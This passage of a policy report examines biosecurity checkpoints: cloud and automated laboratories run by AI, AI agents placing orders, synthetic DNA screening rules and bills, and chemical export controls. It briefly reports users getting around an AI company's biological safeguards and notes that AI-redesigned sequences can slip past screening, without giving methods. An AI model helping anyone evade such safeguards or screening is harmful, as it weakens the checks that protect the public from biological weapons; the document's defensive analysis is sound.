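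*Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes how a customer uses a cloud lab. The customer creates a profile with personal details, a company or university affiliation and a means of payment, then specifies the experiment in detail using the provider's software. Some customers send in their own samples, while others use the provider's stock. Robots run the experiment, and many laboratories let the customer watch the data arrive and adjust the work during the run. The customer then downloads a report. The laboratory sometimes ships a physical product too, but often the customer gets only data.

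A cloud laboratory customer who receives only data acquires no material. This is one reason Brockmann and colleagues expect misuse of these laboratories to help mainly with developing and testing a weapon. They think it highly unlikely that anyone could use one for military-scale production without detection, and turning the result into a weapon would remain a separate problem. They also wrote that customers still needed enough laboratory experience to define an experiment and foresee how it might fail. AI has probably reduced this need for experience since May 2025, because models have improved at the kind of judgement needed to foresee failures.

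Contract research firms sell a similar service, but their own staff do the work. The client describes a project, agrees on the scope and price with the firm, and receives results or samples. Hiring a firm can make up for the client's lack of skill as well as the lack of a laboratory, with no AI involved.

People disagree about how common cloud laboratories are. A guest on Sam Harris's podcast put the number at "dozens, maybe a hundred". A biologist's essay in reply, *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, counts only a handful that an outside scientist could hire, mainly Emerald, Strateos and Ginkgo Bioworks. By April 2025, RAND had identified 15 cloud laboratory organisations worldwide, but most seem to run internal platforms for private companies.

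According to the essay, customers also cannot simply log in. Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year. Each provider has its own software for describing experiments, and its staff have to work with each new customer to adapt the procedure to the machines. For a small, unusual project, a cloud laboratory is probably more trouble than it is worth.

These obstacles are commercial and technical, so they may not last. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, found that setting up an experiment on a robot was surprisingly slow. They built an AI system that translates a scientist's goals into the robot's language, according to the laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026). Such a tool would remove much of the need to learn a provider's software, but it would not lower the price of the contract,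 and the user would still have to answer the provider's questions about what the work is for.

### What providers and governments check

In 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security reported to the president on AI and weapons of mass destruction. According to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats*, the department found that access to laboratories was still a hurdle but warned that cloud laboratories could allow people to develop parts of a weapon unnoticed. Its recommendations, which were not binding, included more oversight of access to remotely controlled laboratories.

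More than two years later, American rules still barely cover whom a cloud laboratory may serve. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a November briefing for members of Congress, describes a mixture of federal law, guidance and self-governance, in which the only overarching federal rules with enforceable penalties cover a list of especially dangerous organisms and toxins. It mentions cloud laboratories but lists no rule written for them. A White House policy of 5 November tells recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The policy may affect what a laboratory can buy, but it does not directly regulate the experiments the laboratory sells.

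Export controls can also apply. The Australia Group, which has 43 participants including the European Union, maintains common lists of organisms, toxins, chemicals and equipment that require an export license. Participants can also require a license for unlisted items they suspect are meant for a weapons programme. But governments designed these controls mainly for goods, and the controls fit poorly with cloud laboratories, whose main product is data. Brockmann and colleagues recommend that governments begin by telling cloud laboratories what the law already requires, since many young companies don't know.

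Most checking is therefore up to the provider. Emerald authenticates its users and compares their commands with authorised experiments, according to *Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper on safety in automated laboratories. At least some other providers screen the types of experiment customers request. According to the essay on cloud laboratories, staff will also ask about a customer's procedure and goals, and anyone trying to make a pathogen would face "some awkward conversations".

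These conversations may be the best check at present, but how well they work is unclear. Brockmann and colleagues point out that legitimate research and weapons research can look alike, particularly if the work involves nothing on a control list. They also question how well a small company can verify that a customer belongs to a given university. Checking affiliations would probably hinder a non-state group more than a state, because a state has real institutions of its own.

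AI could make it harder for providers to screen customers through conversation. A provider may currently trust a customer partly because they talk like a scientist, and a chatbot can help almost anyone do that. Providers would do better to rely on facts they can confirm independently, such as the customer's employer or a safety committee's approval.

Several proposals would make customer screening (checking that a buyer is who they say they are and has a legitimate use) more consistent. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a plan by researchers in the field, points to a proposal for an industry consortium like the one DNA suppliers already have, and does not endorse a new agency or a treaty. A common standard matters because a customer in one country can design an experiment that robots carry out in another. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes three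 tiers of checks modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules. The proposal covers AI tools for designing proteins, but the reasoning also applies to laboratories. Nobody can reliably predict what a new design will do, so it makes sense to check the person requesting it more closely.

### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots

The best-documented case of AI directing a commercial cloud laboratory is harmless. OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston and asked it to make a standard test protein more cheaply. The method, cell-free protein synthesis, uses the protein-making machinery of cells without growing the cells. Its many ingredients affect one another, so finding a good mixture takes a lot of trial and error.

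GPT-5 chose the mixtures. Software checked that the robots could physically carry out each design, the robots ran it, and the results went back to GPT-5, which analysed them and designed the next round. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, report six rounds over six months, with 480 plates and 29,527 different mixtures. (OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives higher totals, of 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures.)

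The ingredients of the best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698. These figures exclude the robots, the staff and the AI. The mixture also produced 27% more protein per litre. Michael Jewett, the Stanford bioengineer whose laboratory had set the previous record, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

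People still did a lot of the work, including preparing the ingredients and loading and unloading the machines. When some solutions formed solids or the robots dispensed them unevenly, Ginkgo's staff tested the solutions by hand and changed them. Between the third and fourth rounds they also improved the DNA and the cell extract used in every mixture. In the fourth round GPT-5 gained access to the internet and to the paper describing the previous record, and performance jumped. The $422 figure comes from tests that the team ran by hand in small tubes. The 40% is therefore a result for the whole team, and nobody can say how much of it GPT-5 would have achieved with less skilled people.

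GPT-5 helped the researchers decide what to buy, but people still did the buying and could get only what was on sale. It suggested so many new ingredients not in stock that the researchers asked it to rank them. Staff then bought the ones that were commercially available, and several ended up in the best mixtures. GPT-5's suggestions included some ingredients that mattered in the record-setting paper, before it had been given that paper. It also suggested various enzymes, but most of them were not on sale, so the team left them out.

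OpenAI acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one production system, and that the work still needed experienced operators. It has since released several stronger models.

### An automated laboratory in Shanghai

In November 2026 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a more ambitious system, AutoDNA, in *Nature*. A user types a request in ordinary language, and several AI agents divide up the work of searching the literature, selecting ingredients, designing the experiment, writing the code that runs the instruments, and analysing the results. EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026) reports that AutoDNA made DNA with yields comparable to those of experts.

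In the longest demonstration, AutoDNA used 11,382 hardware operations to store digital data in DNA and read it back without error, according to 江 (2026), *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, a report in China's science press. Long runs are a hard test because a biological experiment can go wrong without any machine reporting a fault. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists contamination and sample mix-ups among the usual causes.

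In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, the geneticist and biosecurity writer Turner (2026) writes that people still had to build and configure AutoDNA, prepare and replenish its supplies, deal with a few equipment failures and interpret some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, with no living cells or animals.

Other robots do handle living cells. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, which combines AI agents with a two-armed robot and grew cell cultures about as well as people working by hand. AI seemed to help Active Site's novices most with cell culture, yet nearly a third of them still failed at it. Someone with a robot that does this work well doesn't need to learn the skill. Chan and colleagues put automated experiments in their highest risk category because, they argue, the danger grows with the system's autonomy and access to tools.

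That lowers the skill barrier for anyone with access to such a machine, but these machines are scarce. AutoDNA, for example, is a university installation with more than 20 types of instrument. For now, automation mostly replaces the need to learn laboratory skills with the need for access to an automated laboratory.

Before an experiment starts, AutoDNA tests its code in a simulation, which can catch mistakes such as measuring a sample before it is in the instrument. Ginkgo's software similarly confirmed that GPT-5's designs were possible. Neither check assesses whether the experiment should be run. In a *Nature* commentary that Turner quotes, James Zou wrote that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity" and called for laboratories to screen experiments before running them. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) draws the same distinction and says that a laboratory's biosecurity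 record must state which requests are allowed, how requests reach human review and which roles are accountable.

### When software places the order

In the Ginkgo project, people bought what the AI suggested. The next step is for an AI agent to buy things itself. The Google DeepMind paper *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI is making scientific ideas easy to produce, so the shortage will be of the money and laboratory time needed to test them. It proposes markets in which AI agents and human researchers negotiate and trade for these resources. Tasks could pass between agents and across several institutions.

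A seller in such a market needs to know who the customer is. American guidance from 2024 on buying synthetic DNA defined a customer as an "individual or entity", such as an institution, according to a fact sheet from the Center for Health Security (2024). An AI agent is neither a person nor an institution, so under this definition the customer is whoever the agent acts for. That seems right for laboratory services too, because otherwise a seller could approve an agent without finding out who would receive the results.

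Contract law already partly covers orders placed by software. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 US states have adopted, software can form a binding contract even if no human reviewed the terms. The person using the software generally has to pay.

Responsibility for harm is harder to settle. In many countries, prosecutors have to prove intent to convict someone of breaking export controls, and Brockmann and colleagues warn that this could be difficult when people have little involvement in an automated experiment. An agent that places orders adds to the difficulty, because the person who gave it a broad research goal may never have seen the order, and the company that made the agent may not know what its customers are doing. If a particular person has to approve each sensitive order, investigators can at least find out who approved it.

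The seller should therefore verify the identity of the person or organisation behind the agent, confirm that they authorised it to buy this kind of thing, and go back to them if the order is unusual. The seller should give little weight to the agent's account of the purpose, because an agent can repeat a false story without recognising it as false. Chan and colleagues recommend matching limits on the agent's side, including only the permissions the task requires, human approval before any safety-critical action, and a complete log.

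Checks like these will also flag people with harmless motives. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that some users had got around its biological safeguards, including restrictions on users in certain regions. The Congressional Research Service notes that the company called them "working scientists" and did not say they intended harm. Breaking an access rule is therefore weak evidence of a dangerous purpose, and a provider that wants to know more about a user's purpose has to ask about it.

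### Records and witnesses

Outsourcing makes a harmful project harder to hide because it involves other people. A cloud laboratory records every action and all the data, which investigators can use as evidence. Staff at a contract research firm may recognise a worrying project and refuse it. Aum Shinrikyo apparently avoided legitimate collections of microbes because it feared leaving a trail, and a modern laboratory's records are far more detailed than an order form.

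This is a strong argument against the idea that outsourcing is an easy way past the physical barrier. It applies best to people who fear being caught. Records do less to deter someone who is willing to die or who works for a government that will protect them. They also help mainly after the harm has begun, which is late in a pandemic. Refusing a request can prevent harm, but only if someone reviews the request and understands it.

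Automation makes it less likely that a person will scrutinize an experiment. The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks said of AutoDNA, "You set up this operation, and then you're not in the loop." Haibo Chen, one of its creators, replied that an automated laboratory would need its own biosecurity plan, including explicit human approval and the ability to pause an experiment. These measures would restore some of the scrutiny that a human technician routinely provides.

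Contract research firms are the greater worry, according to the essay on cloud laboratories, even though they still have technicians who might notice a problem. Much of the riskiest work in biology is small-scale and unusual, and skilled staff can do more of it for a client than robots can. Whether a firm adds protection or removes it depends on how carefully it chooses its projects, and there is little public evidence about that.

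Dangerous customers are also harder to spot in a larger market. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has 10,000 customers, one of whom means harm, and that its screening flags 90% of dangerous customers and 1% of innocent ones. It would flag about 100 innocent people, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct, and staff would soon learn to expect false alarms. A provider with 50 customers who each pay $250,000 a year can get to know them all. If cloud laboratories become as cheap and easy to use as their founders hoped, they will have too many customers to know personally and will need formal checks instead.

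Someone who owns the equipment doesn't have to convince a provider to do the work. The essay mentions liquid-handling robots that cost about $16,000 and can be controlled with free software and an AI coding assistant. But the owner still has to buy everything that goes into the machine, and the essay warns that a beginner who runs into hardware trouble might have been better off learning to pipette.

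## Does checking orders for synthetic DNA close the main gap in biology?

Synthetic DNA is DNA that a company makes to order from a written sequence. The term here also covers RNA, a related molecule, and "nucleic acid" is the technical name for both. A researcher designs the sequence on a computer and uploads it to a supplier's website, and the supplier sends the molecule by courier. Vaccine developers rely on this service, as do many laboratories that run experiments for remote customers.

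Someone who wanted a virus used to need a sample of it. In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook in New York built a working poliovirus from its published sequence and DNA bought from suppliers, and one of them described the experiment as a warning. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces today's checks on DNA orders back to that experiment.

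Christine Wormuth of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) describes buying DNA as the step at which "digital ideas become physical reality". An AI model can help with the design before that step and the laboratory work after it, but somebody has to make the molecule. The supplier is therefore a natural place in the supply chain to check orders.

The fullest argument for checking DNA orders is *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), which staff at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wrote for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Sentinel Bio and its research partners had compared DNA with more than 200 other places where a government could intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets. A seller can learn almost nothing about a buyer's purpose from an order for pipettes, but an order for DNA shows who is buying and what they want to make. Restricting a more specialised item might only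 push an attacker towards a different pathogen, whereas most ways of engineering a pathogen need synthetic DNA. The market is also fairly small, with about 200 companies selling gene-length pieces, roughly 70% of them in the United States, China and the European Union.

Sentinel Bio pays for work on screening, so it has a stake in this conclusion. IFP also acknowledges that nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a weapon. Checking orders would have made no difference to Aum Shinrikyo or the anthrax letters. Screening protects against a route that AI may open to more people, but so far there are no recorded attempts from which to judge how well it works.

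### What happens to an order

Suppliers begin with customer screening, checking that buyers are who they say they are and have a legitimate use for the DNA. Most large suppliers follow a protocol from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group formed in 2009. Customers give their institution, address and contact details, and the supplier compares their names with government lists of people it may not sell to. Staff also look for warning signs, such as a stated purpose that doesn't fit the customer's job.

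The next step is sequence screening, in which software compares the order with databases of known genes. It also compares the proteins the DNA would produce, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. Traditionally, the software flags an order if its closest known relative is a regulated organism or toxin, a rule called "best match".

An expert reviews each flagged order, because a flag doesn't prove danger: harmless microbes share many genes with dangerous ones. The expert then accepts the order, asks for more checks on the customer, or rejects it. The extra checks might include asking what the DNA is for and confirming the answer with the customer's institution. Many people who order worrying sequences have good reasons. Vaccine developers, for example, need to work with parts of the pathogen they are targeting.

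If the doubts remain, the company refuses the order, and American guidance advises it to contact the FBI. Epstein and colleagues point out that companies find it difficult to report customers. Customers trust them with commercially valuable designs, and a supplier known for calling the police over misunderstandings would lose business.

Finally, the company keeps a record of the order, usually for eight years. This matches the time limit for prosecuting someone under the main federal law against possessing biological agents without a peaceful purpose. Records let investigators trace an order that looked innocent when the company shipped it. They may also deter people, as Aum's apparent reluctance to order from microbe collections suggests.

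Some newer software checks orders without revealing the customer's design. SecureDNA, a free system that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, encrypts both the order and the database before comparing them, which also prevents anyone from reading the database to find dangerous sequences.

### Cost and false alarms

The main expense in screening DNA orders is human review, since the software is fast and some of it is free. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed screening without human review, which would have been quicker and cheaper, but they withdrew the proposal within months after critics objected that it was less thorough. Since then the price of DNA has kept falling while the cost of an expert's time has not, so screening makes up a growing share of what customers pay.

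AI may make it cheaper to check customers who order synthetic DNA. A study cited by IFP found that checking one customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, and that the AI-assisted check was at least as accurate. A typical gene order costs between $70 and $210, so the human check adds 7% to 20% to the price of a first order, and the AI-assisted check adds less than 2%. A credential accepted by all suppliers would save more, because a researcher who buys from three suppliers must currently pass three separate checks.

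There is less evidence on false alarms. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* puts the accuracy of several existing tools at 95%, but that figure doesn't separate missed threats from harmless orders flagged by mistake. A company that received 1,000 harmless orders a day and wrongly flagged 5% of them would have to review 50 a day by hand. None of these figures covers delay, which may matter more than a few dollars to a scientist waiting to start an experiment.

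Analysts in Britain estimate that mandatory screening would return £3.50 for every £1 spent. They put the net gain at £150 million a year over 20 years, which implies a cost of about £60 million a year. The cost estimate is reasonably reliable. The benefit estimate depends on how likely a man-made pandemic is and how many of them screening would stop, and no one has good figures for either.

### Uneven checks and AI-designed sequences

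In outside tests, screening has been uneven across the industry, even among companies that say they screen. The IGSC called one well-known test misleading, but IFP says that unpublished studies done with the industry's help support the general finding.

Screening is uneven because the companies that do it pay for it while the public gets the benefit, and competitors that don't screen can sell more cheaply and deliver faster. Screening companies have therefore repeatedly asked governments to require their rivals to screen too.

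Companies also disagree about what to look for. Governments regulate lists of organisms and toxins, but for years none specified in enough detail which DNA sequences suppliers should flag. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, formed in 2024 by suppliers, software developers and scientists, has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk to offer regulators a common standard. Independent auditors could then test suppliers against it. Several groups are also working on ways to check related orders together, since a single short piece of DNA carries less information than a whole gene.

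Screening that compares orders against a list of known dangerous sequences can miss sequences designed with AI, because a new design can be dangerous without closely resembling anything on the list. After researchers demonstrated this problem, developers updated their screening software, which then missed about 3% of the redesigned sequences. A more lasting fix is to predict what a sequence would do rather than which organism it resembles. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) are hopeful about tests being developed by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, to measure what a screening tool can detect.

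In June IFP judged that AI-designed sequences were not the most urgent problem, because a small set of harmless proteins redesigned in the same way had not reliably kept working, and because an attacker needs no clever design if some companies don't screen at all. Five months later Sentinel Bio, the campaign's main funder, sounded less comfortable. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that advances in AI agents mean many current screening methods may need further repairs. They add that checking gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, and that they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being robust.

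### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended common screening standards and suggested that scientists with federal grants should buy only from companies that met them. It took almost 20 years to put these proposals into practice.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the first guidance on screening synthetic DNA orders in 2010. It was voluntary, covered only double-stranded DNA and asked companies to look for sequences from organisms and toxins that the law already regulated. Officials turned down requests for a broader list because scientists could not yet reliably tell from a sequence whether it was dangerous. A 2015 review found that most suppliers followed the voluntary guidance. HHS widened it in 2023 to cover RNA, shorter pieces, dangerous sequences from unregulated organisms, and the makers of DNA synthesis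 machines.

The 2024 framework, which resulted from President Biden's executive order on AI, was the first to attach a penalty. Researchers with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that declared they met the standard. The requirement was due to start on 26 April 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and some universities no longer knew which rules applied. The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

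| | 2010 guidance | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Condition of federal funding | Condition of federal funding |
| Length threshold, in DNA letters | 200 | 200, then 50 from October 2026 | 50 |
| Who vouches for the screening | Nobody | The supplier | NIST |
| Records | 8 years | At least 3 years | At least 8 years |
| Benchtop machines | Not covered | Checks when sold | Machine must refuse unauthorised jobs |

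The third row is probably the most important change. Under the 2024 framework, a supplier could qualify by saying that it screened orders. That is weak assurance, because outside tests have found companies that say they screen but do it badly.

### What the new policy requires

Under a national screening policy, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another institution, will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified companies, called "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) through a screener that NIST has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records. HHS will publish the list of suppliers, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from CITI Program, a company that trains research staff.

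NIST will do most of the technical work. It will write the standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences and the method for identifying them, and test screeners and suppliers itself. The verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so reports will no longer depend entirely on a company's willingness to turn in a customer.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which let a laboratory make synthetic DNA itself instead of ordering it from a company. These machines date back to the 1980s, but newer ones can make longer pieces and avoid some of the hazardous chemicals. Under the new rules, a machine must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Earlier rules dealt with who could buy a machine. Controlling each use matters because a machine may last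 for years and change hands.

Institutions have good reason to comply. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that a violation can bring immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility. One researcher's breach can count against the whole institution. Compliance also affects payments under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, so a false statement could be expensive. The requirements are being phased in and take full effect in October 2027.

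### Buyers and machines that the policy leaves out

All of these penalties work through federal money. Companies, private laboratories and individuals who don't take it can still buy from any supplier willing to sell to them. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

The share of orders that go unchecked may be less than a quarter, because a supplier with both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who helped to found SecureDNA, hopes the policy will have that effect. But NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to take on the cost. The people who most worry biosecurity specialists are also unlikely to have a federal grant, and the university scientists who do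 have one already work under institutional supervision.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of a story in *Science*, reports several experts' reactions to the policy. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much so quickly. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". If the agency falls behind, the certificates that everything else depends on will be late or superficial. Esvelt also welcomed the policy, but thought that some important wording was vague, that the length threshold left a weakness, and that universities' biosafety officers would have a lot of extra work.

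Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objected that the policy applies only to new benchtop machines. Many older ones are already in laboratories, and the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy them back but doesn't require it. This problem should shrink as the old machines wear out, and today's stock is small. Sentinel Bio thinks building in controls now is far easier than altering thousands of machines later, but in November it knew of nobody working full-time on securing them. Export controls already apply to the more capable machines, although some manufacturers have reported unknowingly breaking those rules.

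A later administration could also rewrite the policy, as this one replaced its predecessor's, so suppliers risk spending money to comply with requirements that won't last.

### Bills before Congress

Only Congress can extend the requirement to the whole market. In January 2026 Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). It would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by all companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the United States, whoever the customer is. The department would keep a list of worrying sequences, and suppliers would face audits. The bill also supports ways to spot a worrying pattern across several orders without exposing customers' designs. Fines could reach $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation, according to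 PolicyRisk's summary, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

Senator Tom Cotton's office lists several large suppliers and laboratory companies among the supporters of the proposed screening law, including Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks. These companies have good commercial reasons to support it, since they already pay for screening and a law would make their cheaper rivals pay as well. Mehta and Hopkins warn that the largest firms find compliance easiest and could be protected from smaller competitors. Free or shared screening services would reduce that danger.

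A bipartisan companion in the House, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. NTI wants sponsors to merge the two bills into one law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. A narrower bill, H.R. 3029, deals with NIST's technical standards and moved from the House to the Senate in July. As introduced, it would have authorised $5 million a year for that work. This addresses Endy's worry, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

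The campaign's most visible moment was an open letter in June 2026, which GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reprints in full. Its signatories, including the Nobel laureate David Baker, who designs proteins with AI, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory for both DNA and the machines that make it. They call the evidence on AI's present-day risk "genuinely mixed" and argue that screening would be worthwhile on any view of AI.

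That is largely true, but not everyone accepts the underlying risk. Epstein and colleagues describe the view that screening requirements are mostly for show, since researchers who use synthetic DNA already work under institutional rules. This argument is fairly persuasive for university laboratories, but it has little bearing on buyers with no institution, whom the November policy doesn't cover either.

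### Rules in other countries

Suppliers can ship DNA across borders, so American rules cover only part of the problem. Britain published guidance in October 2024 that resembles the American version. Under it, suppliers should verify every customer and have them update their details every 18 months, but compliance is voluntary. The British government has since called mandatory screening a priority.

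The European Commission went further in December 2025, when it proposed a Biotech Act that would require companies selling synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders and benchtop machines to have screening built in. Fines could reach 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expected the EU to adopt the act in 2027. New Zealand included a similar requirement in a wider gene technology bill, which stalled over a dispute about genetically modified organisms. China has about a third of all gene suppliers, more than any other country. It has no national screening rule, although some of its largest companies belong to the IGSC.

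The share of the world's supply that is already covered depends on whether one counts companies or capacity. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that less than 10% of known suppliers (69 of more than 700) have screening that an outsider can identify. But in 2017 the IGSC estimated that its members had about 80% of the world's capacity for making genes. Both figures could be right, because a few big companies do most of the business and some small ones may screen without advertising it. The number of companies matters more for security than their size, because an attacker might need only one small order.

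American buyers do have some influence on suppliers abroad. They account for perhaps 30% to 40% of the world market, and a foreign company that wants to sell to federally funded scientists will have to meet American standards. IFP describes a German supplier that adopted better screening software for this reason. The effect will be weakest on small suppliers that sell only locally. In interviews across 15 African countries, researchers reported little or no screening by the companies they used, mainly because few of those countries had clear rules. Zakaria and colleagues advise starting with basic checks, since such suppliers might ignore a standard that assumes the latest technology.

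### The targets for 2030

By 2030, Sentinel Bio and the Institute for Progress want more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want honest customers to still get DNA cheaply and easily, and attackers to be unable to tell which companies might let an order through.

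The obvious objection is that one careless supplier is enough. IFP replies that someone who can't tell careless suppliers from careful ones takes a risk with every order. A simplified version of the argument shows how much depends on what happens after a refusal. Let c be the share of companies that screen, e the chance that a screening company catches a dangerous order, and r the chance that a refusal ends the attempt, because police step in or the person gives up. Someone who picks companies at random and keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability

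(1 − ce) / (1 − ce(1 − r))

The table below takes e as 0.9, to match the second target, and r as an invented 0.5.

| Companies that screen | Chance that one order succeeds | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 95% |
| 20% | 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 55% | 71% |
| 80% | 28% | 44% |
| 100% | 10% | 18% |

Raising coverage from 10% to 20% achieves very little, and far less than raising it from 50% to 80%. In the more detailed model behind the targets, the benefit also rises quickly once coverage passes 50% to 60%. But if refusals have no consequences (r = 0), anyone who keeps trying will eventually succeed, even at 80% coverage. Reporting a suspicious order is therefore as important as refusing it.

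Meeting both numerical targets would still leave a 44% chance in this example. That calculation leaves out people who never try because they fear getting caught, and IFP's argument relies heavily on this deterrent effect. IFP compares it to the effect of LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities where LoJack was introduced, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison is encouraging but too favorable, because a professional car thief steals repeatedly and will sooner or later pick a car with a tracker, whereas someone planning an attack may need only one delivery and may not expect to survive.

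Secrecy about which companies screen orders also conflicts with the new American policy. IFP warns against publishing lists of these companies, because malicious buyers could use them to avoid screening. HHS is going to publish a list anyway, since scientists required to use certified suppliers need to know who they are. Malicious buyers will still face some uncertainty, because a company missing from the list may still screen. A law that covered every supplier in the country would largely remove the conflict, which is a good argument for the bills in Congress.

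### Other sources of biological material

Screening works best against someone who has no dangerous organism or laboratory job and must order DNA from a company. Like other checks on buyers, it does much less against insiders and states.

Gronvall's broadest objection is that people can alter organisms in many ways without having DNA made from scratch. Sentinel Bio, which partly agrees, calls synthetic DNA the most valuable control point in biology, but IFP describes live pathogens as "comparably important", because someone who already has one has much less need to order its genes. So even if every DNA order were screened, people could still use live pathogens, which the campaign's own strategists consider nearly as important to control.

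Existing controls on that route are patchy, since federal rules and export licenses mainly cover listed organisms and toxins. Sentinel Bio has started a second programme covering live pathogens, ready-made pieces of DNA, contract research firms and automated laboratories. Monrad and colleagues hope to apply what they learned about checking customers from the DNA campaign and to combine warning signs from different kinds of supplier. Gronvall would put more of the money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether a pandemic is deliberate or natural.

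## Do controls on chemicals reduce harm, and for how long?

Unlike an order for synthetic DNA, an order for a chemical usually doesn't show what the customer wants to make, because most of the chemicals that matter for weapons also have ordinary uses, and some have millions of buyers. But governments have controlled chemicals for much longer than they have screened DNA, so we know more about what happens when they cut off a supply.

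Four sets of rules matter most here. They work at different levels, from relations between countries down to the shop counter.

| Control | Whom it covers | Main tools | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Member countries and their industries | Declarations and inspections | In force |
| Australia Group lists | Exporters in 42 countries and the EU | Export licenses | In use, updated in June 2026 |
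| EU Regulation 2019/1148 | Sellers and the general public | Licenses and reports of suspicious purchases | In force, with no expiry date |
| US chemical site security rules | Sites holding dangerous chemicals | Security standards, inspections and staff vetting | Lapsed in July 2023 |

### The treaty and the export lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and all but four countries have joined it. It sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how much legitimate use they have. Schedule 1 chemicals have almost no use except as weapons, and countries may keep only small amounts of them for purposes such as medical research. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large volumes. Countries declare the relevant sites, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check them.

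The Chemical Weapons Convention's checks are strictest for Schedule 1 chemicals, which are also the easiest to check because they have so few legitimate users. Inspectors can visit all of those users, and anyone else who tries to get the chemicals looks suspicious. The treaty also requires its members to outlaw chemical weapons in their own countries, which closes the legal gap that Aum Shinrikyo benefited from in Japan.

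Inspectors mostly check what governments choose to declare. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and inspectors said for years that its declaration was incomplete. According to the chair of the Australia Group (2026), the OPCW reported a "significant discovery" of undeclared munitions, chemicals and equipment there in May 2026, more than a year after the fall of the government that had hidden them. The chair also expressed grave concern about the alleged use of hazardous chemicals against Ukraine, including one from Schedule 3, and called for strict controls on exports of that chemical.

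The Australia Group's export controls are meant to stop a weapons programme from buying abroad what it can't make at home. The group had 15 members in 1985, its officials said on its fortieth anniversary. It isn't a treaty organisation, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes participation as voluntary. Each government decides for itself whether to license a shipment, so two members can decide differently about the same buyer.

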